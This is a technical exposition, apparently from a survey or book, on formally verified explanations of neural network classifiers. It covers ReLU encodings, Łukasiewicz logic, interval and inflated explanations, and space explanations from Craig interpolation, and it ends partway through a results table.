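### One binary variable for each ReLU

Optimisation software can do the same check. In a mixed-integer linear program, some variables may take only whole values, and a variable a that is 0 or 1 can stand for the choice between the two cases of a ReLU. The encoding needs bounds on z. For the second hidden unit, the domain gives −8 ≤ z2 ≤ 4, and the constraints are

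- h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ z2
- h2 ≤ 4a2
- h2 ≤ z2 + 8(1 − a2)

If a2 = 1, the last line becomes h2 ≤ z2, so h2 = z2. If a2 = 0, the second line gives h2 = 0. The first hidden unit has its own variable a1 and constraints of the same form, which reduce to h1 = z1 because z1 lies between 0 and 12. The optimiser then minimises o. With x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 fixed, the minimum is 5, which proves that the explanation is valid. With only x3 fixed, the minimum is −1, and the minimising input (0, 4, 3) is the counterexample.

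Optimisers save time by first letting a2 be any number between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. However, h2 then no longer has to equal the ReLU and can rise as high as (z2 + 8)/3. This makes the proof for {x1, x3} fail. At x2 = 4 the true h2 is 0, but the relaxed h2 can reach 8/3, and the minimum of o drops to about −5.7.

A tighter upper bound on z2 brings the minimum back to 5. Once x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, z2 cannot exceed 0, and with 0 in place of 4 as the upper bound, the constraints force h2 = 0. Much of the speed of modern verifiers comes from computing good bounds with little computation.

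Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. It is exact for the running example whenever each feature has its own range, because a single corner of the box makes h1 smallest and h2 largest. In most networks, the units have their worst cases at different inputs, so the bounds are too wide. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but interval propagation gives a range from −1 to 1.

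When the bounds do not settle a question, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input z could still have either sign, splits the problem into z ≥ 0 and z < 0, and bounds each half separately. This method, called branch and bound, can produce 2ᵏ cases for k undecided ReLUs, although good bounds usually eliminate most of them early.

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the right case (active or inactive) for every ReLU, linear programming can find a counterexample in polynomial time. It is NP-hard because ReLU networks can encode propositional logic. On the interval from 0 to 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only at the endpoints, so a network can use it to penalise every input other than 0 or 1, and further units can compute "and", "or" and "not". An explanation holds when there is no counterexample, so checking one is coNP-complete, where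 coNP is the corresponding class for showing that no solution exists.

### Łukasiewicz logic

Linear arithmetic keeps "true" and "false" and adds numbers to what statements can be about. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz made the truth values themselves numbers, from 0 for fully false to 1 for fully true. In his logic, "not a" has the value 1 − a, and the basic connective ⊕, a kind of "or", adds truth values up to a ceiling of 1:

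- a ⊕ b = min(1, a + b)

Other connectives can be defined from these two. The implication a → b has the value min(1, 1 − a + b), so it is fully true exactly when a ≤ b. The equivalence a ↔ b is fully true exactly when a = b. Truncated subtraction, a ⊖ b, has the value max(0, a − b), which is the ReLU of a − b.

In Łukasiewicz logic, a formula with n variables defines a function from n numbers between 0 and 1 to another such number. Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that these functions are exactly the continuous piecewise linear ones whose pieces have integer coefficients. ReLU networks also compute continuous piecewise linear functions, but their weights are usually fractions. Preto and Finger, in *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, handle fractions with helper variables and side conditions. For example, requiring q ↔ ¬(q ⊕ q ⊕ q) to be fully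 true forces q to equal 1/4.

The running example has a compact translation of this kind. Dividing each feature by 4 gives variables y1, y2 and y3 between 0 and 1, and h2/4 is then (y2 ⊖ y1) ⊖ y3. The class is c1 when this is at most a quarter of 2y1 + y3. Helper variables r1 and r3 supply the quarters. The side conditions r1 → q and y1 ↔ (r1 ⊕ r1 ⊕ r1 ⊕ r1) force r1 = y1/4, and r3 works the same way for y3. The whole classifier becomes

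- ((y2 ⊖ y1) ⊖ y3) → (r1 ⊕ r1 ⊕ r3)

which is fully true exactly for inputs in c1. Its truth value is 1 + o/16, with a ceiling of 1. At the instance (1, 1, 3) it is 1, and at (0, 4, 3), which the network only narrowly assigns to c2, it is 0.9375.

Both a neural network and the questions about it can be written as formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, which has a long-studied algebra and existing theorem provers. Preto and Finger express two kinds of question for networks with one output between 0 and 1. The reachability question is whether any input brings the output up to a given value, which becomes a satisfiability problem. The robustness question is whether all inputs within a small distance of any input with a high output, such as 0.8, still score at least 0.5, which becomes an entailment problem. Satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete and validity is coNP-complete, the same as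 in classical propositional logic, despite the extra truth values.

The translation can be the bottleneck. The method Preto and Finger describe first lists every linear piece of the network's function and the region where it applies, and this list can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They plan a direct translation that follows the network's layers, which would avoid the list.

Even a short translation does not explain a decision. The formula above is the same for every c1 decision, and it is harder to read than 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0, which describes the same region. Its connectives look like "or" and "if" but are arithmetic operations. For example, "r1 or r1" means r1 in ordinary logic, but r1 ⊕ r1 is twice r1. To explain a decision, someone would still have to find a shorter condition that entails it and put that condition into words.

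### How far checking scales

Most experiments on larger networks prove a weaker claim than the definition of an abductive explanation requires. They let each free feature vary only within a distance ε of its value in the instance, instead of across its whole domain, and the result is called a distance-restricted explanation.

The explanation depends heavily on ε. In the running example with ε = 1, the worst input is (0, 2, 2), where o is still 2. Every input within distance 1 belongs to c1, so the explanation is the empty set. It contains features only when ε exceeds 11/9, about 1.22.

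*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies this approach to image classifiers. It runs the deletion algorithm with Marabou, a neural network verifier, as its solver. It first tests the pixels that affect the network's score least, since those are the most likely to be unnecessary. On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order. For one image of a zero, changing every pixel by 1 per cent could not alter the class, so the explanation at that ε contained no pixels.

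With incomplete checking, Wu and colleagues could explain the outputs of a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLUs. Their algorithm keeps a pixel fixed whenever the check returns "unknown", so the explanation still guarantees the class but may include superfluous pixels. On a small MNIST network, switching from complete to incomplete checking cut the average time from 175 to 106 seconds and raised the average explanation size from 181 to 331 pixels.

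*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the network before checking an explanation. It merges neurons that behave alike, and the smaller network outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's output. If the range for the predicted class stays above all the others, the explanation also holds for the original network. One toy example, with simplified merging, has three features and predicts class 2. With features 2 and 3 fixed, the merged network's output is between 31 and 59 for class 2 and between 12 and 28 for class 1, which proves that fixing those two features is enough to guarantee class 2.

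With only feature 3 fixed, the ranges are 17–59 and 4–28, which overlap, so the check is inconclusive. The algorithm then looks for an input that changes the class in the original network. If it finds none, it separates some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the toy example, separating one neuron from the other two narrows the ranges to 37–55 and 8–22. These no longer overlap, so feature 3 alone is enough. On real images, the method cut the average time by 36 to 56 per cent. Two of its three test networks use sigmoid units, for which checking relies on enclosures. Their explanations may therefore not be minimal, because the verifier may fail to prove that a feature is unnecessary.

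*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) speeds up the sequence of checks instead. Consecutive checks differ by only one or a few free features, so its algorithm, FaVeX, starts each branch-and-bound search from the cases of the previous one. FaVeX also looks for a new counterexample close to the previous near miss, and it can test many features at once, then fall back to testing them one by one. On a network with 100 ReLUs that classifies small colour photographs, the average time fell from 468 seconds with one-by-one testing to 14 seconds. Both measurements used the same verifier, so the gain comes from the algorithm.

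For larger networks, De Palma and colleagues also change what counts as an explanation. They sort features into three groups: those the verifier has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those it could not decide within the time limit. Later searches may vary the undecided features too, which makes counterexamples much easier to find. On an MNIST network with 230,000 ReLUs, computation under the standard definition took about four hours per image and found no counterexamples. Under the new definition, it took 74 minutes and found counterexamples for 207 pixels, with another 249 undecided.

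| Source | Network | ε | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | MNIST, small fully connected | 0.05 | 175 s |
| Wu and colleagues | traffic signs, 106,416 ReLUs, incomplete check | 0.03 | 8,770 s |
| Bassan and colleagues, merged neurons | MNIST, layers of 200 sigmoid units | 0.01 | 122 s |
| Bassan and colleagues, merged neurons | traffic signs, convolutional with sigmoid units | 0.01 | 10,235 s |
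| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST, 100 ReLUs | 0.2 | 48 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST, 24,600 ReLUs | 0.25 | 613 s |
| De Palma and colleagues | MNIST, 230,000 ReLUs | 0.25 | 4,447 s |

The rows do not form a single trend, because the networks, the hardware and ε all differ, and the last row averages only three images. The largest network was also easier to verify because its developers trained it to resist changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. Even so, 58 per cent of the image's pixels had to stay fixed. An hour per image may be acceptable for an investigation after an accident, but not for explaining every decision as it happens.

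Another approach is to choose a model that is easier to check. A neural additive model runs a separate small network on each feature and adds up the results, so the features cannot interact. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this property to find explanations of minimum size. Their algorithm calculates how far each feature alone could push the total towards the other class, sorts the features by that amount, and, starting with the smallest, lets as many vary as possible without changing the predicted class.

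The class in the running example depends only on the additive score 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3, although the example itself is not additive because h2 mixes all three features. At (1, 1, 3) the score is 17. Freeing x1 can lower it by up to 6, freeing x2 by up to 12 and freeing x3 by up to 15. The score stays positive after any one of these drops, but any two can make it negative, since even the two smallest add up to 18. So only one feature can be free at a time, and every abductive explanation has two features. The algorithm would free x1 and return {x2, x3}.

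Once the features are in order, a binary search finds the cut-off, and the number of checks it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Sorting the features takes further checks, but each involves just one of the small networks. On a breast cancer dataset, Bassan and colleagues' method took 36 seconds per explanation, compared with about 635 for the deletion algorithm, and its explanations averaged 4 features instead of about 16. On a credit-scoring dataset from the company FICO, their method was slower, taking 318 seconds compared with 146 or 250 for deletion, depending on the order of the features, but it still gave smaller explanations.

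They also replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only five to seven seconds, but on the two credit datasets 31 and 25 per cent of the resulting explanations held. The samples missed narrow dips in the functions, as random inputs can miss the small triangle in the running example.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

All these encodings treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. The deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after almost every operation. A claim proved for the exact function can therefore be false for the program.

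The running example shows this at the input (0.2, 0.8, 0.4). In exact arithmetic, h1 = 0.8 and h2 = 0.2, so o = 0 and the class is c1. A program that computes −x1 + x2 − x3 from left to right in standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds 0.8 − 0.2 up to 0.6000000000000001. This makes h2 slightly above 0.2, which gives a score of about −0.0000000000000002 and class c2. If the program subtracts x3 from x2 first, no rounding error occurs and the class is c1. Software libraries and graphics processors often choose the order of additions for speed, so the same network can give different classes on two machines.

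Few inputs lie this close to the boundary, but explanations are more likely to reach it than ordinary inputs, because they are meant to be as weak as possible. The condition "x1 ≥ 0.2, x2 ≤ 0.8 and x3 ≥ 0.4" guarantees c1 in exact arithmetic, and loosening any of its three bounds would break the guarantee. The input that meets all three bounds exactly is the one for which the left-to-right program outputs c2.

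Rounding also affects some of the verifiers. SMT solvers for linear arithmetic usually compute with exact fractions, but optimisers and verifiers that run on graphics processors mostly use floating-point numbers. Bassan and colleagues list numeric tolerances among the limitations of the complete verifiers that their method for additive models relies on.

One remedy for rounding error is to prove a claim with a margin, such as o ≥ 0.001 instead of o ≥ 0. The guarantee then holds if the total rounding error stays below the margin, which must be established separately for each network, and the explanation becomes slightly narrower. The alternative is to encode the floating-point operations bit by bit, in the order the program performs them. The proof then applies to the actual program, but every addition becomes a large propositional formula, so the method works only for much smaller networks.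 Changing the order of operations also requires a new proof.

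## Explanations that give each feature a range

An interval explanation gives each listed feature a range of values instead of a single value. Kolárik and colleagues define it as a condition "lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each feature i in X" that guarantees the class, whatever values the other features take. For the running example, they give the ranges 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4 and 3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4, with x2 free. These ranges cover 18.75 per cent of the domain, while the fixed values x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 cover zero per cent.

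Checking a box takes the same kind of solver call as checking fixed values, except that each equation becomes two inequalities. In this box, 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 is smallest at (1, 4, 3), where it equals 5. A value of 0 would be enough for c1, so the box could be larger.

### Widening one value at a time

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, start from an abductive explanation X and widen, or "inflate", its values. An inflated explanation assigns a set of values Eⱼ to each feature j in X, and these sets must meet three conditions:

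- Each Eⱼ contains the instance's own value vⱼ.
- For every x in F: if xⱼ is in Eⱼ for each feature j in X, then κ(x) = c.
- Adding any further values to one of the sets, while the others stay as they are, breaks the guarantee.

As in Ji and Darwiche's general reasons, the sets need not be ranges. Kolárik and colleagues point out that a maximal set can have gaps even for a real-valued feature, although Izza and colleagues' algorithm searches only for unbroken ranges.

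One example is a small classifier of accident risk. It rates every adult driver as low-risk, and rates young adults and seniors as high-risk if their car is red, blue, green or black, and as low-risk if it is silver or white. For a young adult with a red car, the only abductive explanation fixes both features. The algorithm then adds the other values of each unordered feature one at a time, and removes a value if the solver finds an exception. It keeps "senior", blue, green and black, and removes "adult", silver and white. The result, "young adult or senior, with a red, blue, green or black car", covers all eight high-risk combinations instead of one.

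Ordered features need a different search because they may have infinitely many values. In another example, a model predicts a student's grade from four marks between 0 and 10. The score is the larger of the project mark and 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B. The quiz and project marks together are an abductive explanation for this grade.

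For each limit of a range, the algorithm first tests whether the limit can move to the end of the domain. The quiz mark can fall to 0, because the project mark alone secures the B. It cannot rise to 10, because full marks in the exam and homework would then earn an A. The algorithm therefore raises the upper limit in steps of a chosen size δ until a check fails. With δ = 0.2, it stops at 6.6, because a quiz mark of 6.8 would allow a score of 9.04. The algorithm then widens the range for the project mark to 7–8.8.

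The exact limits are just below 6⅔ for the quiz and just below 9 for the project, so the step size leaves out a little of each range. Smaller steps leave out less but need more solver calls. With δ = 0.001, the upper limit of the quiz mark alone would take 1,667 steps. Izza and colleagues suggest large steps followed by small ones, or binary search, which halves the remaining uncertainty with each call and would need about 13 calls. Binary search works because if a range keeps the guarantee, so does any narrower range inside it.

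Tree ensembles need no step size, because the algorithm can add the intervals between their thresholds one by one, as it does with colours. Izza and colleagues tested this on random forests of 100 trees, and widening took 7.7 seconds on average. On one dataset with 40 features, the widened explanations covered about 5 × 10³⁸ times as much of the domain as the originals. The factor is so large because the originals confined each of about 23 features to one tiny interval between neighbouring thresholds, and the gains multiply across features. On the iris data, where explanations listed about two features, the factor was roughly 900.

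On the heart attack neural network of Labbaf and colleagues, widening raised the share of features that had some room to vary, from 38 to 79 per cent. It took about 40 solver calls instead of 13.

### Why the order of the features matters

When x2 is free in the running example, its least favourable value for c1 is 4. A box "x1 ≥ a and x3 ≥ b" then guarantees c1 exactly when 6a + 5b ≥ 16. The upper limits of x1 and x3 can both be raised to 4, because increasing either feature only favours c1. At the instance's values, 6a + 5b is 21, so a and b can be lowered as long as the sum falls by no more than 5.

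If the lower bound on x1 is lowered first, it can fall to 1/6 while the bound on x3 stays at 3. This uses up all the slack, so the bound on x3 cannot fall afterwards. The resulting box, "x1 ≥ 1/6 and x3 ≥ 3", covers 24.0 per cent of the domain. If the bound on x3 is lowered first, it can fall to 2, and the bound on x1 must then stay at 1. This box, "x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2", covers 37.5 per cent. Neither box can grow, and neither contains the other. Infinitely many other maximal boxes lie between them.

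The slack adds a similar length in both cases, 5/6 for x1 and 1 for x3. But the range of x3 was only 1 long, so its length doubles, while the range of x1 was already 3 long. Widening the tightest range first is therefore a good rule of thumb here. In general, the right order also depends on how quickly each feature uses up the slack, which nobody knows in advance for a large network.

The effect of the order in which features are widened depends on the step size. Suppose the algorithm widens x1 first, with δ = 1. The first step, to x1 ≥ 0, fails, so x1 stays at 1 and all the slack goes to x3. The search ends with the box that covers 37.5 per cent, whereas very small steps would have led to the one that covers 24.0 per cent. Kolárik and colleagues suggest using a similar effect deliberately, by stopping the widening of each feature after a fixed number of steps. The result may not be maximal,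 but it can be easier to compute and have more volume.

### Solving for the limits directly

Rocha Filho and colleagues replace the stepwise search with optimisation. Their first method, Onestep, finds the upper limit of feature i by minimising xᵢ in a single constrained problem, starting from the instance's value vᵢ.

- The class differs from c.
- Features that already have a range stay within it.
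- Features of the abductive explanation that still await their turn keep the instance's values.
- All remaining features may take any value in their domains.

The solution t is the lowest value of xᵢ at which the decision can change. Onestep sets the upper limit to t − ε, for a small ε, or to the end of the domain if the problem has no solution. For the lower limit, it maximises xᵢ below vᵢ and adds ε. Each limit takes a single optimisation, and no step can overshoot. But Onestep still handles the features one at a time, so on the running example it returns one of the two boxes above, to within ε, depending on the order.

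The second method, Twostep, restricts how much range the features handled first can take. In the first pass, it solves the same problems but moves each limit only a fraction p of the way from the instance's value to the limit it finds. In the second pass, it extends each range as far as the other ranges allow.

In the running example with p = 0.5 and x1 first, the lower limit of x1 could fall from 1 to 1/6, but Twostep moves it only halfway, to 7/12. The lower limit of x3 could then fall to 2.5, and Twostep again moves it halfway, to 2.75. On the second pass, the limit of x1 falls to 0.375, which uses up the slack. The resulting box, "x1 ≥ 0.375 and x3 ≥ 2.75", covers 28.3 per cent, compared with 24.0 for Onestep, so sharing the slack reduces the loss from a bad order. With x3 first, which is the better order, Twostep covers less than Onestep, 35.1 per cent compared with 37.5.

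### Results on twelve datasets

Rocha Filho and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 datasets with 4 to 34 features. On each dataset, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which classifies by the sign of one weighted sum, and a ReLU network with one hidden layer as wide as the input. They trained on a quarter of the data and explained the decisions on the rest. Then they counted how many of the dataset's instances each explanation covered.

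The headline result is that Twostep covers up to 72.60 per cent more instances but takes 55.65 per cent more time. Both figures come from one case, the network for the glass data with p = 0.25, where the average explanation covered 2.52 of 214 instances instead of 1.46. Every explanation covers the instance it explains, so the average number of other instances covered rose from about 0.5 to 1.5. The table shows how much the effect varies when p = 0.25.

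| Data and classifier | Features | Instances covered, Onestep | Instances covered, Twostep | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass, network | 9 | 1.46 | 2.52 | 56% |
| Banknotes, SVM | 4 | 36.0 | 49.6 | 35% |
| Diabetes, SVM | 8 | 12.1 | 15.5 | 38% |
| Blood donation, SVM | 4 | 519.9 | 520.9 | 7% |
| User knowledge, SVM | 5 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 28% |
| Wine, network | 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 56% |
| Ionosphere (radar), network | 34 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 107% |

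The extra time hardly matters at this scale, since even the worst slowdown, 156 per cent on the radar data with p = 0.75, meant only about five seconds per explanation. Results for individual decisions also differ widely from the averages. On the banknote data with the SVM, Twostep explanations covered between 66 per cent fewer and 5,000 per cent more instances than their Onestep counterparts. On the user knowledge data, again with the SVM, Twostep covered fewer instances in 89 cases, more in 60 and the same number in 154.

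On the five datasets with 13 or more features, the networks' explanations from both methods covered almost nothing beyond the instance itself. A box's coverage is the product of the fractions of each feature's domain that it allows, so a box that allows half the domain for each of 20 features covers about a millionth of the space. Rocha Filho and colleagues list this loss of coverage as a limitation of both methods.

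They also generated 100 artificial inputs close to each instance, and when they counted these, Twostep gained more often than it lost on every dataset. With the network for breast cancer data, which has 30 features, Twostep improved 136 explanations by this count but only two when they counted real patients. So the boxes grew, but mostly into space without data. The artificial inputs for that dataset differed from the instance by at most a thousandth of each feature's range, so this count covers only the instance's immediate surroundings.

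They did not run the stepwise algorithm of Izza and colleagues. They treat Onestep as an improved version of it and conclude that any method that beats Onestep also beats the stepwise algorithm. Onestep finds each limit more exactly, but exact limits for the early features can leave a smaller box overall, as the running example with δ = 1 shows, so the conclusion needs to be tested by experiment.

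### What "largest" can mean

A decision has many maximal boxes, and choosing the largest requires a measure of size. Three candidate measures give different results for the explanation {x2, x3} of the running example, which leaves x1 free. The least favourable value of x1 is 0, so a box "x2 ≤ b and x3 ≥ c" guarantees c1 exactly when 5c ≥ 4b.

| What to maximise | Best box | Length of the ranges (x2, x3) | Volume |
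|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | x2 ≤ 2.5, x3 ≥ 2 | 2.5 and 2 | 31.3% |
| The narrowest range | x2 ≤ 20/9, x3 ≥ 16/9 | 2.2 and 2.2 | 30.9% |
| Total length of the ranges | x2 ≤ 3.75, x3 ≥ 3 | 3.75 and 1 | 23.4% |

A box can have a large total length because of one long range, even when another is short. Volume is the product of the lengths, so any short range reduces it sharply. Maximising the narrowest range suits someone who needs some tolerance in every measurement, such as an engineer whose sensors all have errors. Widening x2 first produces the box with the greatest total length. Widening x3 first gives "x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≥ 0.8", which has a volume of only 20 per cent. Neither order finds the box with the most volume.

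The difference between length and volume also appears in the results of Rocha Filho and colleagues. On the iris data with the SVM, Twostep's ranges were 1.2 per cent shorter overall but covered 15 per cent more flowers.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, compute a box of maximum size exactly. One solver proposes the largest box around the instance not yet ruled out, starting with the whole domain. A second solver searches that box for a counterexample. If it finds one, the first solver must exclude that counterexample by narrowing the range of at least one feature, and then proposes the next largest box. The first proposed box without a counterexample is the largest valid box. The method relies on the finite set of thresholds in a tree ensemble, and the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

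On random forests for 12 datasets, the largest boxes had on average between 1.02 and 10.7 times the volume of boxes from the order-dependent method, and in individual cases more than 6,000 times. Finding them with the fastest solver took between 0.14 seconds and over three minutes on average, while the order-dependent method always averaged under one second. On half of the datasets, even the largest boxes covered less than 10 per cent of the domain on average, so a better choice of order would not have produced a box that covers much of the space.

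A larger box may also need more conditions. In the running example, "x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 3.25 and x3 ≥ 1.4" covers 39.6 per cent, more than any box that leaves a feature free. It covers 2.1 percentage points more than "x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2" but needs a third condition. Most readers would probably prefer the shorter explanation.

Volume counts every combination of values equally, including those that never occur. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) instead measures coverage only over inputs that satisfy known constraints. Counting the real instances each box covers goes further, giving most weight to common inputs. In the running example, the box "x1 ≥ 1/6 and x3 ≥ 3" has less volume than "x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2", but it would cover more data if inputs clustered at low x1 and high x3. However, the ranking then depends on which instances are in the dataset, and the counts are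 coarse when there are few instances, as in the glass data.

Izza and colleagues also offer a data-based measure, which multiplies together the shares of training data that fall within each feature's range. This product equals the share of data in the box only if the features are independent. For example, if half of all patients are tall and the same half are heavy, the box "tall and heavy" contains half of the patients, but the product is a quarter.

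### Misreading a bound

The limit of a range is where the guarantee ends, but the decision may not change there. With the explanation "x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2", for example, lowering x1 below 1 never changes the class of the instance (1, 1, 3), even at x1 = 0. Among all inputs with x3 ≥ 2 and x1 < 1, 96 per cent still belong to c1. The bound is at 1 only because of the few inputs with x2 close to 4 and x3 close to 2.

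An instance can also look like a borderline case when it is not. Rocha Filho and colleagues explain why an SVM classifies one iris flower, with petals 1.4 cm long and 0.3 cm wide, as the species setosa. Onestep widens the sepal width first and returns:

- sepal width from 2.51 to 4.40, petal length from 1.00 to 1.40, petal width from 0.10 to 0.30.

Both petal measurements sit exactly at their upper limits, as if slightly larger petals would make it another species. Twostep gives up some of the sepal range and returns:

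- sepal width from 2.84 to 4.40, petal length from 1.00 to 1.73, petal width from 0.10 to 0.38.

The flower and the classifier are the same, and only the way of sharing the slack has changed. In a wine example, Onestep even left one chemical measurement fixed at 0.34, while Twostep let it range from 0.34 to 0.48.

For the same reason, the width of a range is a poor measure of how much a feature matters. In one maximal box of the running example, x1 can vary over 96 per cent of its domain and x3 over only 25 per cent. In the other, x1 can vary over 75 per cent and x3 over 50 per cent.

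Izza and colleagues also inflate contrastive explanations, which show what would change the decision. They start from the full domain of each feature that may change and shrink it to a set that still allows the class to change. For the contrastive explanation {x1, x2} of the running example, with x3 = 3, this can give "x1 < 1/6 and x2 > 3.75". Every change to these two features that leads to c2 lies in that rectangle, but half of the rectangle still belongs to c1, because the definition only requires that some input in it changes the class.

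The limits in a box guarantee c1 only when all of them are met. Combining the looser limit from each of the two maximal boxes gives x1 ≥ 1/6 and x3 ≥ 2, which does not guarantee c1. The input (1/6, 4, 2) meets both conditions, but its score is −5 and its class is c2.

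## Explanations that state relations between features

In the running example, an input with a low x1 can still be in class c1 if x3 is high enough, and vice versa. Boxes cannot express this trade-off, which is why combining the looser limits of two valid boxes gave a false explanation. Kolárik and colleagues express it with an inequality that contains both features, giving x1 + x3 ≥ 4 as a condition for class c1. When this condition holds, the sum −x1 + x2 − x3 is never positive because x2 is at most 4, so h2 = 0 and the score is 2x1 + x3, which cannot be negative. The condition covers half of the domain, while the largest valid box around the instance (1, 1, 3) covers 39.6 per cent.

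### Space explanations

Labbaf and colleagues call such a condition a space explanation. A formula φ over the features is a space explanation of class c when

- for every x in F: if x satisfies φ, then κ(x) = c.

The definition allows φ to take any form, so the explanations of the earlier sections are special cases. φ is a list of fixed values if it consists of equations such as x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, and an interval explanation if it consists of a lower and an upper bound for each listed feature. Distance-restricted explanations are also space explanations. With straight-line distance, their region is part of a ball, which no list of ranges can describe.

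The definition refers to a class, so to explain the decision on one instance, φ must also be true of that instance. For example, x1 + x3 ≥ 4 is true of (1, 1, 3), where the sum is exactly 4. The definition also doesn't provide a way to find φ. An algorithm can free the finitely many features one at a time, but there are infinitely many inequalities to try. Labbaf and colleagues therefore take the inequalities from the solver's proof.

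### Reading an explanation from a proof

A solver that finds no input with x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 3 in class c2 can output a proof of this. The proof rarely depends on the exact values, and Craig interpolation extracts the part of them that it does depend on. For two contradictory formulas A and B, a Craig interpolant is a formula I such that

- A entails I;
- I contradicts B;
- every variable in I occurs in both A and B.

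Here A is the instance, and B consists of the network, the domain and the statement that the class is not c1. Because A entails I, the instance satisfies I. Because I contradicts B, every input that satisfies I belongs to class c1. The variables for the hidden units occur only in B, so I contains only features. I is therefore a space explanation of the decision.

For linear inequalities, the interpolant comes from Farkas' lemma. For example, x ≥ 3, y ≥ 2 and x + 2y ≤ 6 contradict each other, because adding x ≥ 3 to twice y ≥ 2 gives x + 2y ≥ 7. Farkas proved that every contradiction among linear inequalities can be shown this way, by multiplying the inequalities by non-negative numbers and adding them to get a false statement without variables, such as 0 ≥ 1.

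To get an interpolant, we add up only A's inequalities, each scaled by its multiplier. The resulting inequality follows from A, and it contradicts B because adding B's scaled inequalities to it gives the false statement. It contains only variables that A and B share. A variable that occurs only in A must cancel within A's sum, since it does not appear in B.

In the running example, write S for 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3. The class is c2 exactly when S < 0, so we can replace the whole network in B by that one inequality. From A we take x1 ≥ 1 six times, x2 ≤ 1 four times and x3 ≥ 3 five times, which gives

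- 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 6 − 4 + 15 = 17.

The condition S ≥ 17 is the Farkas interpolant. Together with S < 0, it gives the contradiction that the lemma guarantees, 17 < 0. We can also get an interpolant by adding up B's inequalities and negating the result. They add up to S < 0, so this interpolant is S ≥ 0. Labbaf and colleagues call the first method "strong" and the second "weak", in the logical sense that S ≥ 17 implies S ≥ 0.

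Any threshold from 0 to 17 also works. In a doctoral thesis on interpolation, Alt introduced a strength factor that selects one of these infinitely many interpolants. The threshold halfway between the two ends gives the condition S ≥ 8.5.

| Condition for c1 | How it arises | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | fixed values | 0% |
| x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2 | ranges | 37.5% |
| S ≥ 17 | strong interpolant | 39.0% |
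| x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | two features, one inequality | 50.0% |
| S ≥ 8.5 | halfway | 69.6% |
| S ≥ 0 | weak interpolant, the exact region | 91.1% |

The strong interpolant covers about as much of the input space as a good box, but it covers different inputs. For example, (1, 4, 2) lies in the box "x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2" but has S = 0, while (0, 0, 4) lies outside the box but has S = 20.

Interpolation can also start from an existing explanation and widen it. If A contains only x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, then x2 occurs only in B and cannot appear in the result. The strong interpolant is then 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 21, and the weak one, which uses the bound x2 ≤ 4, is 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16. A more general starting point does not always give a more general explanation. Compared with starting from the full instance, coverage rises from 39.0 to 54.2 per cent for the strong interpolant but falls from 91.1 to 73.3 per cent for the weak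 one.

### What the proof of a whole network yields

A solver does not have S to work with. It has the encoding with two cases for each ReLU, and its proof must rule out c2 in every case. For the instance (1, 1, 3), the proof can take three steps:

- The first unit is active, because 2x1 + x3 is 5.
- The second unit is inactive, because −x1 + x2 − x3 is −3.
- The score is therefore 2x1 + x3, which is 5 and so not below 0.

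Each step refutes an alternative with linear inequalities, so each has its own Farkas interpolant, and the standard method joins the interpolants with "and". The weak version replaces the instance's numbers with 0 and amounts to "2x1 + x3 > 0 and x2 ≤ x1 + x3". It covers 83.3 per cent of the domain. It misses the rest of c1 because this proof does not cover inputs that activate the second unit. The strong version keeps the instance's numbers, "2x1 + x3 ≥ 5 and x2 ≤ x1 + x3 − 3", and covers 30.3 per cent. Another proof of the same decision could give a different explanation, and solvers search for proofs that are quick to find rather than informative.

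Some of the inequalities may be unnecessary. In both versions, the inequality for x2 is enough to guarantee c1, so we can delete the other one. Deleting an inequality from a list joined by "and" makes the explanation shorter and logically weaker, so it is easier to read and covers more inputs. Labbaf and colleagues use two forms of this reduction. The quick form keeps only the inequalities that the solver used in a new proof. The exhaustive form keeps deleting inequalities until none can be removed without losing the guarantee.

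### Results on medical data and digits

Labbaf and colleagues built these methods into a tool, SpEXplAIn, and tested it on three networks. The heart attack network has 13 features and one hidden layer of 50 units. The obesity network sorts people into seven classes using 15 features and three hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 units. The third network recognises MNIST digits with one hidden layer of 200 units. For the heart attack network, they compared interpolation with fixed values and ranges:

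| Explanation | Features not fixed to one value | Conditions | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
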